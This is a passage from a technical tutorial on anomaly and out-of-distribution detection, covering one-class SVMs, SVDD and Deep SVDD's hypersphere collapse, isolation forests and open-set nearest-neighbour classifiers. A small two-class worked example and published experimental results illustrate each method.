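which is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows. The constant $\gamma$ sets the width: a small $\gamma$ gives a wide kernel, under which even distant points count as similar. The kernel also equals the dot product of two vectors, $\Phi(x)$ and $\Phi(y)$, in a space with many more dimensions than the original one. The algorithm works in that space but needs only the dot products, so it never has to compute the vectors.

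The algorithm looks for a hyperplane (a flat boundary) in the new space that has most of the data on one side and the origin on the other, and is as far from the origin as possible. With a Gaussian kernel, such a hyperplane always exists. Every mapped point has length 1, because $k(x, x) = 1$, and every pair has a positive dot product, so the points all lie on the same part of a sphere centered at the origin. The hyperplane corresponds to a curved boundary around the original data.

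For $n$ training points, the optimisation problem is

$$\min_{w,\,\xi,\,\rho} \; \frac{1}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2 + \frac{1}{\nu n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \xi_i - \rho \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \cdot \Phi(x_i) \ge \rho - \xi_i, \;\; \xi_i \ge 0$$

The vector $w$ gives the direction of the hyperplane and $\rho$ its offset, so the hyperplane's distance from the origin is $\rho / \lVert w \rVert$. The slack $\xi_i$ is positive only if training point $i$ falls on the same side of the hyperplane as the origin, and the parameter $\nu$, between 0 and 1, sets the penalty for such errors.

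Solving this directly would require the mapped vectors. The standard way around that is to attach a weight $\alpha_i$ to each constraint and set the derivatives to zero, which gives $w = \sum_i \alpha_i \Phi(x_i)$. Substituting this back leaves the dual problem, which contains only kernel values:

$$\min_{\alpha} \; \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} \alpha_i \alpha_j k(x_i, x_j) \quad \text{subject to} \quad 0 \le \alpha_i \le \frac{1}{\nu n}, \;\; \sum_i \alpha_i = 1$$

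A new input $x$ gets the score $\sum_i \alpha_i k(x_i, x)$, a weighted average of its similarity to the training points. The detector accepts it if the score is at least $\rho$. Only the training points with positive weights, the support vectors, affect the score. A support vector whose weight is below the upper limit lies on the boundary, so $\rho$ equals its score.

### The ν property

The parameter $\nu$ is an upper bound on the share of training points outside the boundary and a lower bound on the share that are support vectors. Both bounds hold because the weights add up to 1 and none can exceed $1/(\nu n)$. Every training point outside the boundary has this maximum weight, so there can be at most $\nu n$ such points. At least $\nu n$ support vectors are needed for the weights to add up to 1. With 1,000 training points and $\nu = 0.05$, at most 50 points are outside and at least 50 are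 support vectors.

In a two-dimensional test by Schölkopf and colleagues with $\nu = 0.5$, 43% of the training points fell outside the learned boundary and 54% were support vectors. With $\nu = 0.1$, the shares were 3% and 24%. They also proved that both shares approach $\nu$ as the training set grows, if the points are drawn independently from a distribution that doesn't produce exact duplicates and the kernel is suitably smooth.

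However, $\nu$ describes only the training points, so it is not the false-alarm rate on new inputs. Schölkopf and colleagues' theoretical guarantee for new points applies to a cut-off somewhat below $\rho$, so they recommend using a lower cut-off. A developer with enough data can instead set the cut-off on held-back familiar inputs, as with any other score. The cut-off matters in practice because a one-class SVM can reject many familiar inputs, as it does with photographs from known cameras in a test described later.

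### Scores for the worked example

At $\nu = 1$ the weights need no optimisation. Each is capped at $1/n$, so all must equal $1/n$ to add up to 1, and the score is the plain average of the kernel values. Schölkopf and colleagues point out that this is a thresholded Parzen estimate, a classical density estimate that places a small bump on every training point. The optimisation no longer gives a useful offset, because any value at or above the highest training score is equally optimal and would put practically all the training data outside. The lowest training score is a reasonable substitute.

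With $\gamma = 0.5$, the average kernel value is 0.317 at P, 0.183 at R and practically 0 at Q. The lowest training score is 0.248, at (−3, 0) and (3, 0). The detector accepts P and rejects Q and R. Every output-based score in the previous section ranked Q as the most familiar of the three.

Solving the dual problem with a smaller $\nu$ gives the same decisions. The eight outer points of the two crosses become support vectors with weights between 0.106 and 0.134, and the two centres get no weight. The offset is 0.238, and the scores are 0.287 for P, 0.176 for R and nearly 0 for Q. This solution holds for every $\nu$ up to about 0.74, because no weight reaches its upper limit below that value. Even with $\nu = 0.7$, no training point is outside the boundary, so for small datasets $\nu$ can be a very loose bound on the fraction of training points outside.

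The kernel width matters much more. The table shows the average kernel values with $\gamma$ ten times smaller and ten times larger.

| Kernel | Lowest training score | P | Q | R | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide, γ = 0.05 | 0.603 | 0.695 | 0.023 | 0.793 | P and R |
| Medium, γ = 0.5 | 0.248 | 0.317 | ≈ 0 | 0.183 | P |
| Narrow, γ = 5 | 0.101 | 0.058 | ≈ 0 | 0.001 | none |

With the wide kernel, the boundary encloses the gap between the classes, and R scores higher than any training point. For a very wide kernel, $e^{-\gamma d^2}$ is approximately $1 - \gamma d^2$, so the average ranks inputs by their distance from the mean of all the training data, which here is R.

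With the narrow kernel, the accepted region shrinks to patches around individual training points, each extending less than 0.1 units from its point. P lies outside these patches even though it is halfway between two members of class B. The detector has overfitted the training set and would reject almost every new in-distribution input.

### Support vector data description

Support vector data description (SVDD) fits a sphere around the data instead of a hyperplane between the data and the origin. Tax and Duin (2004), in *Support Vector Data Description*, look for the centre $c$ and radius $r$ of a small sphere that contains most of the mapped points:

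$$\min_{c,\,r,\,\xi} \; r^2 + C\sum_i \xi_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \Phi(x_i) - c \rVert^2 \le r^2 + \xi_i, \;\; \xi_i \ge 0$$

The constant $C$ is the cost of leaving points outside. As before, the solution is a weighted sum of training points, with $c = \sum_i \alpha_i \Phi(x_i)$, and the squared distance of a new input from the centre is

$$k(x, x) - 2\sum_i \alpha_i k(x_i, x) + \text{constant}$$

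For a Gaussian kernel, $k(x, x)$ is always 1, so points closer to the centre have a higher value of the same weighted sum that the one-class SVM uses. The dual problems also coincide when $C = 1/(\nu n)$, so the two methods then produce the same boundary.

Other kernels can give different results. With an ordinary dot product as the kernel, no line separates the ten example points from the origin, because they surround it. SVDD still works, but the smallest circle around them has its centre at R and a radius of 3, so SVDD rejects Q and treats R as the most typical input.

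### Tuning the kernel without unfamiliar data

Familiar data alone do not determine the best kernel width. A developer can detect a kernel that is too narrow by checking how many held-back familiar inputs the boundary rejects. This check cannot detect a kernel that is too wide, because a boundary that encloses too much raises no false alarms on familiar data. Schölkopf and colleagues left open how to choose the width, a problem they would have to solve before the method could become an easy-to-use black box.

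One workaround is to tune on artificial outliers. In *Are Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Effective on Large-Scale Datasets?*, Roady, Hayes and colleagues (2019) applied a one-class SVM with a Gaussian kernel to the features of image classifiers and tuned its settings on Gaussian noise. They chose noise so that the tuning would not favour any of the unfamiliar datasets in their tests. However, noise is far OOD, and a kernel width that rejects noise may still be too wide to reject new classes. In the example, the wide and medium kernels both separate P from Q, so tuning on outliers like Q gives no reason to prefer the medium kernel, even though it rejects R and the wide one does not.

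The width also becomes harder to choose as the number of dimensions grows, because distances become more alike. Suppose the inputs have $m$ independent coordinates, each with a standard normal distribution. The squared distance between two random inputs has a mean of $2m$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{8m}$. With two coordinates, the mean and the standard deviation are both 4, so some pairs are much closer than others. With 512, a typical length for a network's feature vector, the mean is 1,024 and the standard deviation is only 64.

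A kernel with $\gamma = 0.5$ would then give two typical familiar inputs a similarity of about $10^{-222}$, so it would treat every training point as almost entirely unlike the others. Widening the kernel to $\gamma = 1/1024$ brings most similarities to between 0.35 and 0.39, but they then barely differ from one another. Real features are correlated, so the problem is usually less severe than in this calculation, but Roady and colleagues note that Euclidean distance often fails in high-dimensional feature spaces with many classes.

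Distances also depend on the units of each column. If the first coordinate in the example is a length in centimetres, converting it to metres moves Q from (10, 0) to (0.1, 0), and the two classes almost coincide. With the medium kernel, Q then scores 0.84, well above the lowest training score of 0.59, and the detector accepts it. Dividing each column by its standard deviation prevents this, but it also gives irrelevant columns as much influence as useful ones.

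The results also depend on what the features contain. Schölkopf and colleagues ran their method on the test images of USPS, a dataset of handwritten digits, to look for bad examples. They added ten coordinates to each image to encode its class label, because without them a clearly written 3 labelled as an 8 would look normal. Most of the 20 worst outliers were atypical or mislabelled. This shows that the ranking can be useful, but not how many bad examples the method missed.

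### Contaminated training data

Training data may contain some unfamiliar inputs, and a boundary that has to include them all becomes too wide. If the example's training set includes Q, the lowest equal-weight score among the training points falls from 0.248 to 0.091, which is Q's score. The detector then also accepts R, which scores 0.167.

Optimising the weights helps only partly. With Q among eleven training points and the medium kernel, the algorithm still rejects R but places Q on the boundary, and therefore accepts it, unless $\nu$ is above about 0.47. At a low value such as $\nu = 0.1$, Q has a small accepted region of its own. Schölkopf and colleagues saw the same effect in their two-dimensional tests, where a few stray points affected the boundary at $\nu = 0.1$ but had almost no influence at $\nu = 0.5$.

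Once a training point is outside the boundary, moving it slightly further out does not change the hyperplane, so extreme values have limited influence. But in a large dataset, the share of training points outside the boundary approaches $\nu$, so a $\nu$ high enough to exclude stray points can also exclude a large share of the genuine data. The user must choose a single $\nu$ as both a guess about contamination and a false-alarm target, even though the two may differ.

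### One boundary or one per class

A one-class SVM usually pools the training data into a single "familiar" class. When labels are available, a developer can instead fit one boundary per class and accept an input if it falls inside any of them. In the example, this makes the kernel width matter less. A detector fitted only to class B's five points rejects R even with the wide kernel, because R scores 0.793, below the lowest training score of 0.916. By symmetry, the detector for class A also rejects R. P scores 0.950 for class B, so it is still accepted.

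A separate boundary for each class is fitted to fewer training points, and a class with only a handful of examples gives little basis for setting a threshold. With 1,000 classes, an unfamiliar input also has 1,000 chances to fall inside a boundary by accident. Separate boundaries are most useful when unfamiliar inputs might fall into large gaps between the classes.

Training a separate model for each class can also reduce the memory and computation required. A dataset of $n$ points has $n^2$ pairwise kernel values, so the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 require 2.5 billion, or 20 gigabytes at eight bytes each. Splitting the images into ten equal classes reduces the total to a tenth. *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution* (Schölkopf et al., 2001) solves the optimization problem by adjusting the weights of two points at a time, which avoids storing all the values at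 once, but the computation still grows faster than the number of examples.

Large datasets make predictions slower too. At least $\nu n$ of the $n$ training points must be support vectors, so with a million points and $\nu = 0.05$, scoring one input requires computing at least 50,000 kernel values.

### Deep SVDD and hypersphere collapse

A kernel fixes in advance which inputs count as similar. Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018), in *Deep One-Class Classification*, replaced it with a neural network that learns this from the data. Earlier deep anomaly detectors mostly reused networks trained for something else, such as compressing images. Deep SVDD instead trains the network to map familiar inputs close to a chosen centre $c$:

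$$\min_{W} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert \phi(x_i; W) - c \rVert^2 + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{l} \lVert W^l \rVert^2$$

Here $\phi(x; W)$ is the network's output for input $x$, and $W^l$ contains the weights of layer $l$. The second term, weight decay, keeps the weights small. After training, the squared distance between $\phi(x; W)$ and $c$ is the unfamiliarity score of $x$. Training processes the data in small batches, so it doesn't need a table of pairwise similarities.

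A network can minimise this loss without learning anything about the data. *Constrained Adaptive Projection with Pretrained Features for Anomaly Detection* (2021) describes the simplest case, in which all the weights are zero and the network gives the same output $c_0$ for every input. If $c_0$ equals $c$, the loss is zero, its lowest possible value, and every input gets an unfamiliarity score of zero. Researchers call this failure hypersphere collapse.

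Several design choices make collapse easier. *One-Class Classification* (2021), a survey, reports that Ruff and colleagues found trivial solutions when the network could learn the centre or had bias terms, which are constants that a layer adds to its weighted sums. A learnable centre can move to any constant output. With a bias term, training can set the last layer's weights to zero and its bias to $c$. They also advised against bounded activation functions, because a unit stuck at its maximum for every input acts like a bias term.

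Deep SVDD therefore uses a fixed centre, usually the average output of the network before training, and omits the bias terms. The centre must also differ from zero, because otherwise setting all the weights to zero would again give a loss of zero. In the worked example, the ten training points average to (0, 0), so the average output of a linear network without biases would be zero before training and unsuitable as the centre.

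Even with these precautions, the objective rewards the network for discarding any variation among familiar inputs, some of which may be needed to distinguish unfamiliar ones. According to *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020), how to prevent collapse in a meaningful way is a recurring question for deep one-class methods.

### Preventing collapse

One remedy is to add a decoder, a second network that rebuilds the input from the features, and penalise reconstruction errors, as *DASVDD* (2021) does. A constant output then no longer minimises the loss, because the decoder cannot rebuild different inputs from identical features. The reconstruction penalty also makes it possible to learn the centre during training. But the method needs a parameter to balance compactness against reconstruction, and according to the paper, a poor choice can make the model optimise only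 one of the two.

Another option is to start from a network trained on a different task. For example, *Constrained Adaptive Projection with Pretrained Features for Anomaly Detection* uses pretrained image networks and tests them with one CIFAR-10 class, such as airplanes, as the familiar data and the other classes as anomalies. Good results in such a test depend heavily on the earlier training. The test also has only one familiar class, so it avoids the problem of gaps between familiar classes.

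A third group of methods gives the network something to keep away from the centre. Some of them generate artificial anomalies close to the familiar data. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Maximum Margin Deep Anomaly Detection*, instead use a small set of real, labelled anomalies. Their loss, apart from weight decay, is

$$r^2 - \nu m^2 + \frac{1}{\nu_1 n_1}\sum_{\text{normal}} \max(0,\, d_i^2 - r^2) + \frac{1}{\nu_2 n_2}\sum_{\text{anomalous}} \max(0,\, r^2 + m^2 - d_i^2)$$

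where $d_i$ is an example's distance from the centre, and $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of normal and anomalous examples. The first sum penalises normal examples outside a sphere of radius $r$, and the second penalises anomalies inside a larger sphere of radius $\sqrt{r^2 + m^2}$. The term $-\nu m^2$ rewards a wide gap between the spheres.

Mapping every input to the centre is no longer the best solution, because the anomalies would also have a distance of zero and the loss could not fall below zero. A network that maps normal examples to the centre and anomalies elsewhere has a negative loss, so it does better if weight decay is weak enough. The decision boundary lies halfway between the two spheres, so its radius stays positive even if all the normal examples collapse to a single point.

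The method also learns the centre and radius together with the network. Deep SVDD usually takes the radius from a quantile of the training distances, and Yang, Huang and colleagues argue that such rules of thumb give an inaccurate boundary. They fix the centre's distance from the origin at 1 and show that the squared distance from the centre, minus $r^2$, equals

$$w \cdot \phi(x) + b + \lVert \phi(x) \rVert^2, \quad \text{with } w = -2c \text{ and } b = 1 - r^2$$

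The centre and radius are then just the weights and bias of a final layer, which ordinary training can adjust.

They report better detection than several recent methods on image and tabular data. However, any advantage over detectors that use only normal data may come partly from the labelled anomalies, and a developer who has none cannot use the method. Tax and Duin had already used negative examples to tighten the boundary of the original SVDD. In both methods, the benefit depends on which anomalies are available. If the labelled anomalies all resemble Q, the loss does not require the network to keep R outside the sphere.

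## Isolation forests

An isolation forest scores an input by how many random splits are needed to separate it from the training data. Like a one-class SVM, it needs no class labels or examples of unfamiliar data, but it computes no distances or kernel values. Fei Tony Liu, Kai Ming Ting and Zhi-Hua Zhou introduced it in 2008 for anomalies that are "few and different". A few random splits usually isolate such a point, while a point in a dense region takes many more. Lecture notes from the University of Bucharest reproduce one of their illustrations, in which a normal point takes 12 splits to isolate and an anomaly takes 4.

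Isolation forests are popular, especially for tabular data. *Theoretical Investigation on Inductive Bias of Isolation Forest* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes them as usually the first choice for anomaly detection.

### Building the trees

Each tree in the forest grows in four steps:

1. Draw a random subsample of the training data.
2. Pick a random feature from those that still vary within the subsample.
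3. Pick a random value between that feature's minimum and maximum, and split the points at that value.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 in each part until it contains a single point or the tree reaches a height limit.

By default, *IsolationForest* in the machine-learning package Weka builds 100 trees, each from a subsample of 256 points. The usual height limit is the base-2 logarithm of the subsample size, rounded up, which is 8 here. Anomalies have short paths, so growing the trees further would take time without helping much to find them.

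To score an input $x$, the algorithm sends it down every tree and counts the splits on the way, which gives the path length $h(x)$. If the path stops at the height limit in a part with $m$ training points, the algorithm adds $c(m)$, an estimate of the splits still needed. The score is

$$s(x) = 2^{-E[h(x)]/c(n)}, \quad c(n) = 2H_{n-1} - \frac{2(n-1)}{n}$$

where $E[h(x)]$ is the average path length over the trees, $n$ is the subsample size and $H_k = 1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/k$. The formula for $c(n)$ comes from binary search trees, which have the same structure. It gives the average depth of a leaf when every place to divide the sorted points is equally likely. For ten points, $H_9$ is about 2.829, so $c(10)$ is 5.658 − 1.8, or about 3.86. For 256 points, $c(n)$ is about 10.25.

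An input with an average path length gets a score of 0.5, and one with half that length gets 0.71. The score approaches 1 as the path length approaches zero. Dividing by $c(n)$ puts forests with different subsample sizes on a common scale, but it doesn't change the ranking of inputs within a forest, so it doesn't affect the AUROC.

Scoring an input takes little computation. With 100 trees and a height limit of 8, it takes at most 800 comparisons, regardless of the size of the training set. With a one-class SVM, the computation per input grows with the training set.

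### Subsampling, masking and swamping

Subsampling saves time and can improve detection when the training data contain anomalies. For example, it reduces masking, in which anomalies form a group and hide one another. Suppose 100 of 10,000 training points are nearly identical fraudulent payments. A tree built on all the data must separate the group from the rest and then split it up, which takes roughly $c(100)$, or 8.4, further splits for each payment. A subsample of 256 contains two or three of the payments on average, so one or two further splits are enough.

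Zheng and colleagues analysed masking for data with one feature. They found that the gap needed to detect a whole group of anomalies at the edge of the data grows with the square of the group's size.

Swamping is the opposite problem, in which normal points lie so close to the anomalies that separating them takes many splits. A smaller subsample contains fewer of both, which widens the gaps between them.

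Small subsamples can miss rare classes in the familiar data. A class that makes up 0.5% of the training data is missing from about 28% of random subsamples of 256 points. Trees built from those subsamples have no branch for that class, so its members may look unfamiliar.

### Scores for the worked example

The worked example has only ten training points, so each tree can use all of them without a height limit. Averaging over every possible sequence of splits gives these expected path lengths:

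| Point | Path length | Score |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1), training | 3.18 | 0.56 |
| (3, 0), training | 3.69 | 0.52 |
| Q = (10, 0) | 3.69 | 0.52 |
| P = (2, 0.5) | 4.15 | 0.47 |
| R = (0, 0) | 4.59 | 0.44 |
| (2, 0), training | 5.12 | 0.40 |

Of the three test points, Q gets the highest unfamiliarity score, which is an improvement on the softmax scores. But its score is the same as that of the training point (3, 0), and lower than those of the four training points at the tips of the crosses, such as (2, 1). A cut-off that flags Q would also flag six of the ten training points.

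Q and (3, 0) have the same score because every split value lies within the range of the training data. No split on the first coordinate can fall between 3 and 10, so both points always go to the right. They have the same second coordinate, so splits on it can't separate them either. The score would be the same if Q were at (1,000, 0). Zheng and colleagues proved that, for data with one feature, the expected path length is constant beyond the outermost training point on each side.

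If Q were in the training set, the first coordinate would range from −3 to 10, and the first split on it would isolate Q with probability 7/13. Q's score would rise to 0.65. A training set that contains some anomalies can therefore help an isolation forest detect similar ones, whereas adding Q to the one-class SVM's training data made the SVM accept it. *On the statistical properties of the isolation forest anomaly detection method* (Pelletier, 2024) proves that isolation forests effectively detect geometrically isolated points within a finite sample. In OOD detection, however, a forest built only on familiar inputs usually has to score new ones.

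Sternby, Thormarker and Liljenstam (2020), in *Anomaly Detection Forest*, criticised isolation forests trained only on normal data, because every short path then comes from an uncommon but normal training point. The forest gives high scores to similar normal inputs and can't distinguish them from more extreme anomalies that end in the same leaf. Their alternative stops dividing the points once a group contains at most 10% of the subsample. It then places splits outside the range of that group, which creates empty leaves for unusual inputs.

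By default, these splits can lie up to one standard deviation beyond the range of the subsample. In the example, the first coordinate has a standard deviation of about 2.1, so a split could fall between 3 and 5.1 and separate Q from (3, 0). The score is constant again beyond 5.1, but an input that far out can already have a high score.

Sternby and colleagues trained both kinds of forest on normal data from 14 public datasets. With all features included, their method had the higher average AUROC on ten. On handwritten digits recorded with a pen, it scored 0.931, compared with 0.789 for the ordinary forest. It did worse on a breast cancer dataset, scoring 0.953 against 0.995. Some of the normal training points in that dataset had extreme values similar to those of the anomalies, and the short paths these points created helped the ordinary forest.

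### Anomalies between clusters

R has the lowest unfamiliarity score of the three test points, although it lies in the gap between the classes. Its score equals that of (1, 0) and (−1, 0), the training points on either side of the gap. A split in the gap sends R to one side, and from then on R follows the same path as the training point on that side.

A real anomaly in the middle of the training data would also be hard to isolate. With a single feature and training values $x_1 < \dots < x_n$, Zheng and colleagues derived an exact expected path length for each value. It depends on the gaps between neighbouring values, $g_k = x_{k+1} - x_k$:

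$$E[h(x_i)] = \sum_{k=1}^{i-1} \frac{g_k}{x_i - x_k} + \sum_{k=i}^{n-1} \frac{g_k}{x_{k+1} - x_i}$$

The first sum is the expected number of splits needed to remove every point to the left of $x_i$, and the second is the same for the right. A point at either end has other points on only one side, so one of its sums is zero. For the values 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 9, the outlier 9 has an expected path length of 1.75, well below the next shortest, 2.73. For 0, 1, 2, 6, 10, 11 and 12, the middle value 6 is also four units from its nearest neighbour, but its expected path length is 2.73, almost the same as the 2.74 of the two end points.

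The gap that a forest needs to detect a central anomaly also grows with the square root of the number of normal points. For a detector based on the distance to the $k$ nearest neighbours, the gap does not depend on that number, though the detector's threshold depends on the choice of $k$. These results are for one feature only. Zheng and colleagues showed that the formula does not carry over to two features, even for four points.

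This weakness matters for OOD detection because familiar data with several classes often form several clusters, and a new class may fall between them.

### Splits along the axes

Each split uses one feature, so its boundary is parallel to an axis. This produces regions of misleadingly low scores that line up with the training data. Moving Q from (10, 0) to (10, 1) raises its score from 0.52 to 0.64, although both positions are far from the training data. At (10, 0), Q has the same second coordinate as six of the ten training points, so splits on that coordinate separate it from fewer training points. The lower scores extend indefinitely along the horizontal axis.

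Isolation forests can also miss an anomaly that is visible only in a combination of features. In a medical table, for example, an adult's height and a toddler's weight may both be common, although no patient in the training data has both. Suppose the training data are the ten points (1, 1), (2, 2) and so on up to (10, 10), and the test input is (1, 10). It breaks the rule that the two coordinates are equal, but each value is within the normal range. Its expected path length is $H_9$, or about 2.83, the same as for the training point (1, 1).

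The extended isolation forest replaces the axis-parallel boundaries with randomly slanted ones. According to Sternby and colleagues, this makes the scores more consistent. A slanted split can separate (1, 10) from all ten training points at once. It can also cross the horizontal axis between (3, 0) and Q, so these two points no longer have to follow the same path. However, slanted splits combine features with different units, so the results depend on how the developer scales the features.

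Other variants change how the algorithm selects splits. *Revisiting randomized choices in isolation forests* (2021) compared several criteria for guiding splits and found that some separate certain kinds of outlier significantly better than random splits do. But a criterion that suits one kind of outlier may not suit another, and developers of OOD detectors do not know in advance which kind to expect.

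### Irrelevant features

Irrelevant features make anomalies harder for an isolation forest to detect because each split picks a feature at random. If an anomaly is unusual in only one of 100 columns, a path of eight splits has about an 8% chance of using that column at least once. In about 92% of the trees, then, the input's path never uses the column that makes it unusual. With ten columns, the chance of using it rises to about 57%. Adding trees makes the average score more stable but doesn't change these probabilities.

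Developers can reduce the problem by selecting columns before they build the trees, such as those with high kurtosis, a measure of how prone a column is to extreme values. *PIDForest* (Gopalan, Sharan and Wieder) instead introduces a forest designed for anomalies that can be distinguished by their values in a few columns. The forest looks for boxes around a point that contain few training points relative to their volume, and a box need not restrict every column.

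Isolation forests have difficulty with network features for both reasons. Eight splits can use at most eight entries of a feature vector that may have 512, and networks often encode information in combinations of entries. In one comparison, described later, an isolation forest did worse than chance on features from a network trained on handwritten digits.

### A forest on softmax outputs

A classifier's softmax output has one probability per class, so it is a shorter vector than the classifier's features. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Outlier Detection Methods*, Diers and Pigorsch (2022) ran a trained network on held-back validation images and fitted an isolation forest to the resulting probability vectors. They treated an unusual vector as a sign of an unfamiliar image. The forest can use all the probabilities, whereas softmax confidence uses only the largest.

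They fine-tuned image networks pretrained on ImageNet separately on five datasets: photographs of cats and dogs, cassava leaves, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Cars196, which covers 196 car models. For each network, the other four datasets served as unfamiliar data, along with textures and house numbers. The table shows the average AUROC over these six.

| Training data | Classes | Validation images per class | Softmax confidence | Isolation forest |
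|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 2 | 2,327 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Cassava | 5 | 378 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 100 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Cars196 | 196 | 8 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| Average | | | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The two methods had the same average AUROC, but the forest's was lower on all six unfamiliar datasets with the CIFAR-100 network and higher on all six with the Cars196 network. Overall, the forest had the higher AUROC in 14 of the 30 dataset pairs.

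The CIFAR-10 result is weaker than it looks because the forest's lead comes entirely from the Cars196 images, where its AUROC was 0.94 against 0.70 for softmax confidence. Without them, softmax confidence is slightly ahead, by 0.927 to 0.921. CIFAR-10 also has an automobile class, so the Cars196 photographs are unfamiliar in style rather than in content. The cat and dog images have the same problem, since CIFAR-10 includes both classes, and softmax confidence did better on them.

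The number of classes could explain why the forest did badly on CIFAR-100, although Diers and Pigorsch did not test this. With 100 classes, each vector has 100 entries, and a path of eight splits uses only a few of them. A tree built from the usual 256 vectors also has only two or three examples per class, however many validation images are available. Uncertain outputs also lie between the clusters that confident outputs form, where isolation forests are weak. Diers and Pigorsch's plots for CIFAR-10 show the unfamiliar images between the familiar clusters, but they argue that such widely spread points are easy to isolate.

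The forest beat softmax confidence on Cars196, even though that dataset has more classes than CIFAR-100 and far fewer validation images per class. This was mostly because softmax confidence did worse, with its AUROC falling from 0.86 on CIFAR-100 to 0.66 on Cars196. The car classifier was wrong on 34% of familiar images, so low confidence was common even for those. The forest's own AUROC was low on both datasets, at 0.71 on CIFAR-100 and 0.78 on Cars196, compared with 0.86 or more on the three datasets with at most ten classes. The number of classes is therefore still a plausible explanation for the forest's performance. The number of validation images per class is less plausible, since the forest did better with 8 than with 100. The five datasets differ in too many other ways to settle the question.

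Diers and Pigorsch also trained gradient boosting, a supervised method, to distinguish the network's validation outputs from its outputs on photographs of food. It reached an average AUROC of 0.92, and 0.99 on Cars196. With examples of unfamiliar images to train on, it therefore extracted much more information about unfamiliarity from the probability vectors than softmax confidence or the isolation forest did.

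### The contamination setting

Diers and Pigorsch considered the error rate at a fixed cut-off more important than the AUROC, because a deployed system has to make a decision. For softmax confidence, they chose the cut-off that 95% of familiar images pass. For the forest, they kept the default settings of the scikit-learn library. With Cars196 as the familiar data and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data, the forest's error rate was 55.43%. The test contained 8,041 familiar and 10,000 unfamiliar images, so a detector that never raises an alarm would have the same error rate. The forest also did no better than such a detector on any of the other unfamiliar datasets, six in all, whether the familiar data was Cars196 or CIFAR-100. It ranked images better than chance, but its cut-off made it useless as a detector.

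Developers can instead set a contamination level, which is the share of the training data that the forest should flag. This moves the cut-off without changing the trees or the scores. With clean training data, the level works as a target false-alarm rate, although its name suggests an estimate of the share of anomalies in that data. Like $\nu$ in the one-class SVM, it applies to the training data and does not guarantee the same rate on new inputs.

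A more recent test on features from a deep network shows how large the difference can be. In *Single-Step Reconstruction-Free Anomaly Detection and Segmentation via Diffusion Models*, Moradi, Grasso and colleagues (2025) looked for defects in photographs of 3D-printed material and tiles. They trained a network to predict the noise added to images of undamaged items, then reduced its prediction for each image to two numbers, which measure irregularities over the whole image and in its most irregular part. They fitted an isolation forest of 100 trees to these numbers, with a contamination level of 5%.

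On the 3D prints, the forest had a recall of 93% and a precision of 77%. With 44 defective and 40 normal test images, these figures imply that it caught 41 defects and raised 12 false alarms, a false-alarm rate of 30%. On the tiles, the same calculation gives 2 false alarms among 33 normal images, close to the 5% target, but the forest caught only 38 of 74 defects. The extra false alarms on the 3D prints may be due to the smaller training set, which had 81 normal images compared with 230 for the tiles, since the cut-off was based on images the network had already trained on rather than held-out ones.

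On both datasets, Moradi and colleagues' method had a higher F1 score, which combines precision and recall, than the five alternatives they tested. But the alternatives used different features, so none applied another detector to the same two numbers. With only two features, the forest avoids the dilution that affects longer vectors, so the result is weak evidence of how it would perform on a classifier's full feature vector.

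## Open-set nearest neighbours and neighbour distance

A nearest-neighbour detector stores the training examples and compares each new input with the closest ones. A relative rule accepts an input as familiar if it lies much closer to one class than to any other, while an absolute rule accepts it if it lies close to stored examples of any class. In the worked example, with reasonable cut-offs, the relative rule accepts Q and rejects R, and the absolute rule rejects Q and accepts R.

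### The ratio rule

Júnior, de Souza and colleagues (2017), in *Nearest Neighbors Distance Ratio Open-Set Classifier*, turned the relative rule into a classifier called open-set nearest neighbour (OSNN). For an input $x$, it finds the nearest training point $t$, then the nearest training point $u$ that belongs to a different class from $t$, and computes

$$\rho(x) = \frac{d(x, t)}{d(x, u)}$$

where $d$ is the distance. The ratio lies between 0 and 1 because $t$ is the nearest point of all. If it is at most a threshold $T$, the classifier gives $x$ the class of $t$. Otherwise it rejects $x$ as unknown.

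| Point | Distance to nearest point | Distance to nearest point of another class | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.5 | 3.04 | 0.16 |
| Q | 7 | 11 | 0.64 |
| R | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With $T = 0.7$, OSNN accepts P and Q as members of class B and rejects R.

If Q moves outwards to $(a, 0)$, its ratio becomes $(a - 3)/(a + 1)$, which approaches 1. The classifier therefore rejects Q eventually, but with $T = 0.7$ only once $a$ exceeds 12.3, and with $T = 0.9$ only beyond 39. The same holds for any data. If $D$ is the distance from $t$ to the nearest training point of another class, then $d(x, u)$ is at most $d(x, t) + D$, so OSNN can accept $x$ only if

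$$d(x, t) \le \frac{T}{1 - T} \, D$$

The accepted region is finite, whereas the softmax classifier in the example labels points across an unlimited region. But the size of the accepted region depends on the distance between the classes. If class A were ten units further to the left, Q's ratio would fall to 0.33, even with Q and class B unchanged.

### Choosing the threshold

Júnior and colleagues choose $T$ by simulating unknown classes. The search treats some of the training classes as unknown, holds back examples of the others, and tries a range of thresholds. It keeps the one with the best normalised accuracy,

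$$\lambda A_K + (1 - \lambda) A_U$$

where $A_K$ is the share of known examples that get the right class, $A_U$ is the share of unknown examples that the classifier rejects, and $\lambda$ sets their relative importance. Ordinary accuracy would depend on how many unknown examples the test happened to contain.

The search needs at least three classes, two to form the ratio and one to stand in for the unknown, so it cannot run on the worked example. It also assumes that real unknown classes will differ from the known ones about as much as the known classes differ from each other. A developer can instead set the threshold from familiar data alone. Leaving out each training point of the example in turn gives ratios between 0.25 and 0.5, and a threshold of 0.5 would reject Q as well as R. Whether Q is rejected therefore depends on how the developer sets the threshold.

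A variant called class verification needs no threshold. It accepts an input only if the two nearest training points belong to the same class. It accepts P and rejects R, whose two nearest neighbours are (1, 0) and (−1, 0). But it would accept Q even at (1,000, 0), where the two nearest points still belong to class B, so the region it accepts is no longer finite.

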